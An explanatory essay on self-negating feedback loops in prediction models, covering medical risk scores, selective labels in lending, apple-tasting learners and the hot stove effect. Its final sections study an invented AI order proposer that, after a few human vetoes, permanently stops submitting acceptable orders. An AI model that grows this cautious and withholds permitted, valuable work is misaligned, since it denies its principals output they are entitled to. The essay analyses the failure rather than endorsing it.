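A recommender makes a click more likely by showing the item it predicts the user will click. Doctors use many medical risk scores to make the predicted outcome less likely, by identifying patients who are likely to get worse and treating them. When treatment works, the patient's record shows risk factors followed by a good outcome. An analyst who fits a new score to many such records may conclude that the risk factors are harmless. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of feedback loop self-negating.

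### A warning of septic shock

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously low within six hours. Doctors who see a high score immediately give fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls that low.

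Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 60 percent risk of low blood pressure if untreated, and all of them then receive a treatment that halves the risk. About 30 will develop low blood pressure. Standard evaluation compares predictions with outcomes, so the model will appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment can look the least accurate, so a hospital may stop using a model that works. They suggest measuring how often clinicians act on the warnings. If clinicians usually do, falling accuracy may mean that the model is working.

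But accuracy also falls for more ordinary reasons. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used routinely and left unchanged throughout. In all four, predicted risks drifted away from observed rates. The drift tracked changes in workflow, such as missing or late input data, more closely than changes in the patients. A hospital's sepsis model may therefore lose accuracy because its warnings are helping to save patients or because blood results are reaching it late.

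### Why the retrained score is wrong

Retraining the model can also end the warnings, less visibly than abandoning it would. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a causal diagram. Before any score exists, a patient's features X affect the outcome Y only through the ordinary course of illness and care. The first score, ρ₀, estimates the chance of the outcome under those conditions. Once doctors see the score, the features also affect the outcome by determining the score, which leads doctors to intervene.

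A new score, ρ₁, fitted to the later records therefore estimates a different quantity:

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

This is the chance of the outcome for a patient with features X, given that doctors have seen the old score. The estimate may be accurate while doctors keep seeing ρ₀. It becomes inaccurate when ρ₁ replaces ρ₀, because doctors then stop making the interventions that kept the risk low. Liley and colleagues call replacing the score this way naive updating. If every doctor saw the old score, the records contain no patients who could show what would have happened without it.

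One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. The numbers here are invented. Each year, 1,000 new patients take the drug, which raises their chance of an admission that year from 10 to 30 percent. Doctors receive risk scores in January and switch anyone with a score of at least 15 percent to a safe alternative, which returns the risk to 10 percent. Each December, an engineer fits a new score to that year's records, which show the drug each patient took in January but not any later switch.

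| Year | Score for patients on the drug | Doctors' response | Emergency admissions | New score in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | No switch | 300 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | Switch everyone | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No switch | 300 | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Switch everyone | 100 | 10% |

In year 1, patients who started on the drug have the same admission rate as everyone else, so the new score gives the drug no weight. Doctors leave the next year's patients on it, and 200 more people end up in hospital. The engineer could not have foreseen this from the year 1 records, on which the new score is exactly right and the old one is three times too high.

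Keeping the old records only delays the problem. If the engineer pools all the years, the estimate for patients on the drug falls from 30 percent to 20, 16.7, 15 and then 14 percent, and doctors stop switching patients in year 5 instead of year 2. Each year the warning works adds 1,000 records in which the drug looks safe. Recording the switches would remove this false evidence, but if doctors switched everyone, no patients would be left on the drug to provide new evidence.

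### Repeated updating

Liley and colleagues also worked out what happens when an engineer repeatedly replaces the score in this way, using only the latest records each time. They assume that a higher score leads doctors to intervene more, which lowers the risk, so the feedback strength b is negative, whereas in most of the earlier examples it was positive. There is exactly one stable score. If b is −1 or below at that point, then unless the scores start there, they never settle and end up alternating between two values. If the response is weak enough, they settle after landing alternately above and below the stable score.

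A risk score that settles after repeated model updates can still lead to poor treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score and give full treatment at 60 percent. Successive scores are then 50, 16.7, 38.9 and 24.1 percent, and they approach 30. A score of 30 percent is accurate, but it gets the patient only half-strength treatment and leaves their risk at 30 percent, even if full treatment is cheap. If doctors instead gave full treatment at scores of 30 percent or more, and proportionally less below that, the score would start at 50 percent and then alternate between 10 and 36.7 percent indefinitely.

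A better method can look worse than the one it replaces. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude score that sorted patients into just two risk levels had an average error of 0.124. A logistic regression would have had an error of 0.056 with no interventions. But it was introduced after simulated doctors had begun acting on the crude score, and its error was 0.197, so a health service that compared the two results would keep the crude score.

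This problem doesn't arise if doctors use a score only to inform patients and never to choose treatment. Otherwise, one remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody computes a score. Doctors give them ordinary care, and the engineer fits the next score to their records. The engineer can't instead use patients who had a score but no treatment, since most of them will be people the old score rated as low risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this remedy to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, and some will miss out on aspirin they needed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can still be the more ethical choice, because without a holdout set the score becomes inaccurate for everyone.

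### Accuracy that comes from harm

Unlike the helpful scores discussed so far, which looked inaccurate, a score that harms patients can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

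In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60 percent chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and their chance is 40 percent with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. A common measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.60 when patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy and rises to 0.71 when they don't, because the additional deaths all occur in the group the model already ranked lower.

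In the drug example, the AUC moves the other way. It is 0.66 before doctors act on the score, assuming half the patients take the drug, and 0.50 afterwards, which is no better than chance. The score can no longer tell patients apart because doctors used it to remove the difference in their risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC means harm and when it means benefit.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
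|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because the model changes treatment for only one of two groups. If the gap between the groups widens, either the healthier group got healthier or the sicker group got sicker, and the earlier practice shows which group changed. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, an earlier practice that was the same for everyone, and an unchanged mix of patients. Few hospitals meet those conditions, and the researchers recommend the table only for judging after the fact whether a model may have done harm. For a new model, they prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it and compares their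 patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

They also proved that, in the same simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatment. Calibrated means that among patients given a 30 percent risk, 30 percent have the outcome. If 30 percent was correct before deployment and is still correct after it, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. With more features the result could fail, because a score can stay right on average if the new treatment helps some patients with that score and harms others.

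Retraining can entrench this kind of harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model estimates a 9 percent chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital turns them away, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If better machines would now save many of these patients, the hospital would never learn this from its own records. The distributor's log has the same gap for large berry orders after the new cold room opens.

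### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service had to deal with naive updating when it prepared a new version of SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland, a government agency, calculates scores every month for most of the population, and family doctors can use them to plan care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which the team built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already see version 3 scores. The team included all six researchers who wrote the 2021 paper on naive updating.

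In tests, the 50,000 people version 4 ranked as most at risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. Some of this advantage may come from version 3's success, because anyone whom doctors kept out of hospital after a high version 3 score counts as an error by version 3. Liley and colleagues could not measure this effect because version 3 was available throughout Scotland, so there was no comparison group.

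Their ideal solution was for doctors to act on version 3 first and then on version 4, matching the conditions under which version 4 was trained. The researchers considered this impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the drug example, doctors would see the old 30 percent instead of the new 10 percent and would keep switching patients. Showing the higher score slightly reduced accuracy and calibration.

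The rule can correct only underestimates. Version 3's parameters date from 2012, and if a risk factor has since become less dangerous, doctors will still see the old, higher score. That is probably acceptable when an unnecessary check-up does less harm than a missed patient.

It is unclear whether doctors receive the higher score. In October 2024, Villegas reported in *Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care* that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting version 4. The developers' undated project page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, describes version 4 as replacing version 3 and does not mention combining them. The plan was to leave version 4 unchanged once in use, as with version 3, so Scotland faces one risky handover rather than the yearly cycle in the drug example.

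### Forgetful scores and cautious proposers

A proposer that withholds an order because the reviewer would veto it prevents a veto, much as a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent a hospital admission. In both cases, acting on a correct prediction prevents the kind of event the model had to learn from to make that prediction.

But a treated patient still has an outcome to record, whereas an order the proposer withholds never gets a verdict. In the drug example, each successful year added 900 good outcomes to the records. These eventually outweighed the 300 admissions from year 0, and the medical score went wrong because the new data were misleading. The proposer gets no new data on the large berry orders it avoids, so nothing outweighs the fifty vetoes. If the engineer keeps those rows and verdicts on similar orders don't raise the estimated chance of approval, it will still be near zero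 after ten years, and the proposer will still avoid large berry orders.

A proposer could also start submitting large berry orders again if its engineer trained it only on the latest month's data. That data would contain no large berry orders, so the proposer's estimate for them would depend on similar orders, such as the small berry orders that the reviewer approves. If the cold room were still too small, the reviewer would veto the large orders and the cycle would repeat. If the distributor had built the larger room, the reviewer would approve them, and the engineer would finally have evidence that the old vetoes were out of date.

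## Missing verdicts and uncorrected pessimism

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records show repayments and defaults only for the people it accepted. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

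Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart tests. Suppose a quick test catches 80 of 100 patients who have a disease. If doctors order the definitive test for everyone with a positive result but for only a tenth of those with a negative result, their records will contain 80 sick patients whom the quick test caught and about 2 whom it missed, so the quick test will seem to catch 98 percent of cases.

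*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist but are hidden and labels that never exist. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, but a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The distributor's log lacks both kinds. The reviewer would presumably have some verdict on a withheld order if an engineer showed it to her, but goods that nobody ordered have no sales or spoilage to record.

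The weighting that corrected the police records does not work here, because cases below a fixed threshold have no chance of being recorded. This is probably one reason De-Arteaga and colleagues argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

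Lakkaraju and colleagues got around the gap by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. An analyst can remove the 20 that an algorithm rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90 and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. All these defendants were released, so their outcomes are on record, and the comparison is fair if both judges see similar defendants. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same difficulty for new AI systems, since the data for judging them come from the decision process they are supposed to improve. A proposer with one fixed threshold can't use the judge comparison, because it has no verdicts from a more lenient proposer.

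### Apple tasting

Computer scientists studied learning from one-sided feedback long before they used the term "selective labels". In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) considered a learner that receives cases one at a time, accepts or rejects each, and gets feedback only on those it accepts. In the example that gave the problem its name, the learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

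This differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and always sees what the chosen machine pays. Bechavod and Roth (2022) point out in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* that a learner that accepts a case finds out how both choices would have turned out, while one that rejects it does not even find out whether that was a mistake.

The missing feedback has a measurable cost. Take a learner that sees the true label of every apple, and suppose it wrongly tastes at most M₊ apples and wrongly discards at most M₋. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to turn it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

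M₊ + 2√(T M₋),

as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, summarise the result. The second term is the price of checking. Suppose the taster samples each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p. Over T apples, this wastes at most about pT tastings. Whenever its rule is wrongly discarding good apples, it throws away about 1/p of them before a tasting reveals the error, and it has at most M₋ such errors to find. The sum pT + M₋/p is lowest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T M₋). With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the taster checks 2 percent of its discards, and this term allows up to 400 mistakes. A learner that saw every label would wrongly discard four apples.

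Raman and colleagues give two examples in which the direction of the initial error matters. In one orchard, every kind of apple is good except one. A learner that tastes everything makes a single mistake, on the rotten kind, and then knows to avoid it. In the other orchard, only one kind out of infinitely many is good. With full feedback, a learner could discard every apple until it was told that it had just thrown away a good one, and would again make only one mistake. Without that feedback, even the best learner's mistakes grow in proportion to √T in the worst case. It can keep discarding the good kind without knowing, or keep tasting rotten apples while looking for the good kind.

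A proposer chooses which orders to draft, whereas the classic apple taster receives apples in a sequence set by someone else. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the next case, as a firm does when it decides which applicants to interview. In some problems, choosing the sequence can reduce the growth in mistakes from proportional to the number of cases, n, to at most log n. It doesn't help much in the orchard with one good kind, where the paper's theorem still gives a rate of roughly √n.

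Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner that never randomizes can learn everything a randomized one can, provided at least one of the rules it considers fits every label. But in the orchard with one good kind of apple, it still has to taste apples that are probably rotten.

### Refusing people who would repay

An organisation that simply retrains on the cases it accepted makes no such checks. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small constructed example of how badly this can go.

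Every applicant in the example would repay a loan. Each has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90 percent of them and +1 for the rest. The bank estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the parameter θ must lie between 0 and some maximum B. The bank lends to anyone whose score θx is at least 0, which means an estimated chance of at least 50 percent. If θ is positive, everyone with x = −1 has a negative score, so the bank refuses 90 percent of applicants.

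The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The accepted applicants all have x = +1 and all repay, so the average loss on their records is log(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B.

If the bank could see everyone's label, the average loss would instead be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ is not negative, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then has a score of exactly 0, which meets the threshold, so the bank lends to everyone. The table uses B = 5.

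| θ | Share accepted | Loss on accepted applicants | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.644 | 0.734 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.007 | 4.507 |

A bank that starts at θ = 0.1 moves to θ = 5 after one round. Its loss falls almost to zero on its own records but rises sixfold on all applicants. The records contain no defaults, yet the new model gives 90 percent of applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying.

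The model doesn't affect the applicants, so the distribution map is constant and the example has no performative effect. With full labels, retraining would reach the stable model in one round. With labels only from accepted applicants, retraining from θ = 0 or θ = B returns the same value. But a bank stays at 0 only if it starts exactly there, since retraining from any positive value, however small, takes it to B in the next round.

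The example is a worst case that depends on a very rigid model. With a single parameter, raising the score for x = +1 must lower the score for x = −1 by the same amount, so the model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. If each group had its own parameter, good results from one group would no longer lower the other group's score. But the bank would still have no data on the group it refused, and so no reason to start accepting it.

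Another possible repair is to predict the missing labels and train on the predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes such a label predictor as a way to measure fairness across a whole population. In the example, however, a predictor trained only on accepted applicants would repeat the bank's mistake. At θ = 5, it would give the refused applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying, and retraining on those predictions would produce θ = 5 again.

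Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender over 400 rounds, with 100,000 applicants per round. They took the initial credit scores and repayment rates from real data and wrote a rule for how the lender's predictions changed the scores. Their own method, a robust form of retraining that a later section describes, ended closer to the model that full labels would have produced than retraining only on accepted applicants did. Two other results are relevant to the distributor. Reusing data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as badly as using only the latest accepted applicants, so a long history does not make up for missing labels. A "doubly robust" estimator, a standard statistical correction that combines predicted labels with weights, diverged. The researchers suggest that its assumptions may fail when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted, which fits the warning from De-Arteaga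 and colleagues.

### Groups that never enter the data

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, studied what happens when a model keeps refusing the same kind of person. They say that a system censors a kind of case if every model from some point onwards refuses it, so that its label never enters the data. "Censors" has its statistical meaning of missing observations here and does not imply suppression. Censoring isn't always a mistake. For example, the applicants a lender refuses might really have defaulted, but the lender's records would look the same if they would have repaid.

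Their main example is people without a credit history. A lender's model predicts that they are unlikely to repay, so the lender refuses them and they cannot build the history that would raise their score. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million. The same thing can happen in drug discovery, where chemists test only the molecules that a model scores highly and may never test a good one that looks unlike earlier successes.

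In their first simulation, a group made up 15 percent of applicants, and the researchers removed from the initial training data every member of the group who would have repaid. The first model so learned to predict that nobody in the group would repay. The lender refused all of the group's applicants in every round, even though it retrained the model each time on all the data it had collected.

The usual performance measure did not reveal the problem. The AUC, here the chance that the model ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults, was 0.811 on the collected data but only 0.660 on an unbiased sample of all applicants. A lender that began with representative data had an AUC of 0.795 on its collected data and 0.756 on the unbiased sample. Comparing the two systems on their own collected data would therefore have favored the one that refused a whole group.

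Chien and colleagues then produced the same permanent refusal in other ways.

| What went wrong at the start | AUC on collected data | True AUC | AUC on collected data without the problem | True AUC without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good cases from the group were missing | 0.811 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| The lender applied a different approval standard once | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.774 | 0.756 |
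| One feature of the group had different values | 0.787 | 0.614 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

The second row matters most for a proposer. A lender might tighten its standard during a recession and relax it a few months later. In the simulation, a single adjustment in the first period kept the group out for good, because the data collected under the adjusted standard shaped every later model. An engineer who raised a proposer's threshold for one busy month could cause the same lasting exclusion.

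Errors in the labels can also start the process. Suppose 70 out of 100 people in a group have good outcomes. A model that accepts anyone whose chance of a good outcome is above 50 percent should accept the whole group. But if 40 percent of the good outcomes are wrongly recorded as bad, the data contain only 42 good outcomes, and the model refuses the whole group. More data would ordinarily help an analyst notice such errors, but the group produces no more data once the refusals begin.

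The AUC on collected data was higher than the true AUC in all eight settings of a larger comparison by Chien and colleagues. A gap does not prove censoring, since the lender with representative data also had a small one. In practice, a lender can't calculate the gap, because the true AUC requires labels for the people it refused.

The researchers set up these simulations so that the group would be refused at first. The simulations show that retraining fails to correct such a refusal under these conditions, but not how often real lenders make one. Real applicants also share many features with people outside their group, so a real lender may learn more about them from the people it accepts than the simulated lender did. Chien and colleagues found that approving a few refused applicants at random let the model correct itself, an approach that a later section discusses.

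### Why the lasting errors are pessimistic

If a bank overestimates how likely a group is to repay, it lends to them, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. But if it underestimates them and refuses to lend, it gets no repayment data that would correct the error. Underestimates therefore last longer, even if both errors are equally common at first.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The learner's pessimism lasts because it stops sampling what it believes to be bad. Denrell and March argued that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and resistant to change without being cautious by character, because learners that repeat whatever has worked will come to avoid risky and novel options.

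Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect occurs even when the learner only samples less instead of stopping. In his example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner takes two samples, then takes ten more if their average is positive or only one more if it is negative. She then averages all her samples.

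| First two samples | Share of learners | Mean of first average | Further samples | Mean of final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive average | 50% | +0.564 | 10 | +0.094 |
| Negative average | 50% | −0.564 | 1 | −0.376 |
| All learners | 100% | 0 | | −0.141 |

The further samples average 0, so they only dilute the first impression. After a good start, the first two samples are two of twelve, so the impression shrinks to a sixth of its size. After a bad start, they are two of three, so two-thirds of it remains. The learners' only mistake is to take a plain average of their samples, yet overall they rate an option worth 0 at −0.141. Denrell reports that 58.7 percent of them end with an estimate below zero, although an exact calculation gives 58.5 percent.

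If a learner takes k samples at first, then h more if their average is above a cutoff c and l more if it is not, the average error is

−[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/(2σ²)),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the payoffs and the option's true value is 0. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, c = 0 and σ = 1, this gives −0.141.

The formula also shows which options are underestimated most. The error grows with σ, which is the bias against risky options that Denrell and March described, and at σ = 5 it is −0.705. With 20 initial samples instead of two, it would be only −0.025, so new options are underestimated more than familiar ones. The error is largest when the cutoff equals the option's true value. If the cutoff is far from that value, nearly all learners start on the same side of it and take the same number of further samples, so the first impression hardly affects how much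 they learn.

Denrell proved that the bias arises for any payoff distribution, and not only under this sampling rule. Learners' final average is too low in expectation if they take more samples the better their first average was, and too high if they take more samples the worse it was. The bias fades if sampling continues for long enough.

Giving more weight to recent results doesn't remove this pessimism. Suppose each new result counts for 20 percent of the updated belief. The first impression still has a weight of 80 percent after one more sample, and falls to 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, only after ten. This learner forgets old results only as new ones arrive, whereas the engineer of the proposer in the previous section discarded last month's data regardless of what had replaced it. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or less reliable learning makes people more willing to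 try risky and new options. But it also makes them persist longer with options that really are poor.

Some evidence suggests that the effect occurs in people. Denrell cites laboratory experiments on risk taking, field data on company executives that fit the theory, and research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts a stranger finds out whether the trust was deserved, but someone who refuses usually doesn't. Online reviews may have the same bias, since customers avoid a product with bad early reviews and so never write the better ones that would correct its rating.

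### When sampling stops altogether

A bank that refuses everyone in a group collects no more data on that group. Setting l to 0 in Denrell's formula represents this case, and it changes the average error from −0.141 to −0.235. About 68 percent of learners end with an estimate below zero, because the half who started below zero never sample again and some of the others fall below zero later.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that retraining can leave such errors in place forever, even if the learner starts with a random sample of labelled cases. In their setting, one case in ten belongs to a type that shares no features with the other cases, so labels from the others don't help estimate its value. Suppose the initial sample includes 25 cases of this type, the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1, and the type's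 true value is 0.1 above the cutoff for acceptance. The learner's estimate then has a standard error of 0.2 and falls below the cutoff 31 percent of the time. When that happens, the learner rejects every later case of this type, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Each wrong refusal does little harm, however, because the theorem covers only types barely worth accepting. If the true value were 0.5 above the cutoff, the same 25 labels would lead to a wrong refusal only 0.6 percent of the time. With a reasonable initial sample, chance alone seldom leads a learner to give up on something valuable. Large and lasting errors are more likely when the early sample is tiny, when it is unrepresentative, as in Chien and colleagues' simulations, or when the option improves after the learner has given up on it. The large berry orders are an example of the last case, since the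 fifty vetoes were correct when the reviewer gave them.

Plain retraining can also work well in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2007 study of spam filters by Sculley, in which the random checks proposed by Helmbold and colleagues did worse than retraining on the mail that the filter let through. Junk mail and ordinary mail share much of their vocabulary, so a filter can probably learn a good deal about rejected messages from accepted ones. The theorem assumes the opposite extreme, in which a type shares no features with anything else.

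### Learners that allow for small samples

A plain average treats an estimate from three samples as no less reliable than one from twelve. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options of this sort tend to be, and moves only a little away from it when there are few samples.

Denrell proved that Bayesian learners are unbiased on average. If the options' true values have a mean of 0 and the learners know this, their final beliefs also have a mean of 0, however they decide how much to sample. This is because a Bayesian learner's current belief equals her best forecast of what she will believe after seeing more data. If she expected further samples to lower her belief, she would lower it now.

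Most of these learners nevertheless end up with a belief below zero. Denrell drew the true values from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and kept the earlier rule of two samples followed by ten or one. When the noise in each payoff also had a variance of 1, 53.4 percent of learners finished below zero, and with a noise variance of 5, 57.7 percent did. The average belief is still zero because the pessimists, who have seen only three results, mostly hold mild beliefs, while some of the optimists have seen twelve and become convinced that their option is very good.

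Denrell says most learners underestimate, but he compares their beliefs with the mean of all options rather than with the value of the option each learner sampled. A Bayesian learner in this example underestimates her own option exactly half the time, because the true value is equally likely to lie above or below her estimate, whatever results she has seen. The finding is therefore narrower than it sounds, but it still affects decisions, because a learner who drops every option she believes to be below average will drop 57.7 percent of the options when only half are below average.

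The guarantee also assumes that the learner's prior is correct and that the options don't change. After fifty vetoes and no approvals, a Bayesian proposer would be right to give large berry orders a very low chance of approval while the cold room was small. It would give them the same low chance after the larger cold room opened, unless its prior allowed for changes in the reviewer's standards.

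## How a proposer's caution removes its own rejected examples

A proposer that handles many kinds of order can give up on good kinds by chance if it judges each kind on only a few verdicts. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to show how these losses add up.

### A model with 100 kinds of proposal

Suppose the distributor's proposer can draft 100 kinds of order and can propose each kind up to ten times per round. The reviewer has a fixed 2 percent chance of vetoing each proposal from 50 of the kinds, a 20 percent chance for another 30 kinds, and a 60 percent chance for the remaining 20. After each round, the proposer permanently drops any kind that received four or more vetoes in its latest ten verdicts.

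A cutoff of 40 percent makes sense if a veto costs the distributor 1.5 times what an approval gains it. An order with a 40 percent chance of a veto then breaks even, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5, so the proposer should drop the kinds of order with a 60 percent veto chance and keep the other 80 kinds.

For a 20 percent kind, the chance of three or fewer vetoes in ten verdicts is

0.8¹⁰ + 10(0.2)(0.8⁹) + 45(0.2²)(0.8⁸) + 120(0.2³)(0.8⁷) = 0.879.

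The proposer therefore has a 12.1 percent chance per round of dropping a 20 percent kind by bad luck. The same calculation gives 94.5 percent for a 60 percent kind and 0.003 percent for a 2 percent kind. A single test is fairly accurate, but the proposer repeats it every round and permanently drops any kind that fails once. Only 0.879¹⁰, or 28 percent, of the 20 percent kinds survive ten rounds.

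The table gives expected results per round, rounded to whole orders. Net value counts each approval as 1 and each veto as −1.5.

| Updates so far | Proposals | Approvals | Vetoes | Veto rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 19.0% | 525 |
| 1 | 775 | 705 | 69 | 8.9% | 601 |
| 2 | 732 | 676 | 57 | 7.7% | 591 |
| 5 | 657 | 616 | 42 | 6.3% | 554 |
| 10 | 583 | 556 | 27 | 4.6% | 516 |
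| Ideal: only the 60% kinds dropped | 800 | 730 | 70 | 8.75% | 625 |

Almost all of the first fall in vetoes comes from learning, since 113 of the 121 vetoes that disappear were on 60 percent kinds. The later fall comes mostly from useful proposals that the proposer no longer makes. After ten updates, the veto rate is about half the ideal rate, but the distributor gets 174 fewer approved orders per round than it could. From the ninth update on, the proposer is worth less to the distributor than it was before it learned anything.

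The rule gets worse because the mix of kinds changes. On average, the first update drops 18.9 of the 60 percent kinds and 3.6 of the 20 percent kinds, so 16 percent of its drops are mistakes. The next nine updates together drop 1.1 of the 60 percent kinds and 18.1 of the 20 percent kinds, so 94 percent of their drops are mistakes. Once the bad kinds are gone, nearly every veto falls on a kind worth proposing, and the proposer mostly drops good kinds that happened to be vetoed more often than usual.

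The set of kinds the proposer submits can shrink but never grow. A one-off change of standard, like the one Chien and colleagues simulated, can make it shrink faster. If, for one busy month, an engineer made the proposer drop a kind after three vetoes, the proposer would lose 32 percent of its remaining 20 percent kinds, as many as in three ordinary months.

### Many stable points

More data cannot undo these mistakes once the proposer has made them. Suppose that, from now on, every kind the proposer submits receives an unlimited number of verdicts per round. Let S be the set of submitted kinds, p_k the true veto chance of kind k, and q_k the model's separate estimate for that kind. With squared loss, the average loss on the new records is

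Σ w_k [(q_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)], summed over the kinds in S,

where w_k is kind k's share of the records. Retraining sets q_k = p_k for every submitted kind. The estimates for withheld kinds don't appear in the sum, so the new records give no reason to change them.

If retraining doesn't change the estimates for withheld kinds, a policy is stable as long as every kind it submits has a true veto chance below 40 percent and every kind it withholds has an estimated chance of at least 40 percent, however wrong that estimate is. The proposer can therefore withhold the twenty 60 percent kinds together with any selection of the other 80, and retraining will never change the policy. There are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, such selections. The resulting policies range from proposing all 80 acceptable kinds, which is best, to proposing nothing.

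Changing the proposer's estimate for any kind of proposal it withholds does not change the loss, so neither the 2020 convergence theorem nor Hardt's results rule out these extra stable points.

With unlimited data in the first round, when the proposer was still submitting all 100 kinds, retraining would have reached the best stable point immediately. But the proposer gets only ten verdicts per kind, so chance determines which acceptable kinds it stops submitting, and retraining on later data doesn't bring them back.

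### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player responds as well as possible to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. He may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about those responses too. If we treat the reviewer's fixed veto chances as facts the proposer must learn, all 2⁸⁰ stable policies are self-confirming, but a proposer with correct beliefs about every kind would choose only the best one.

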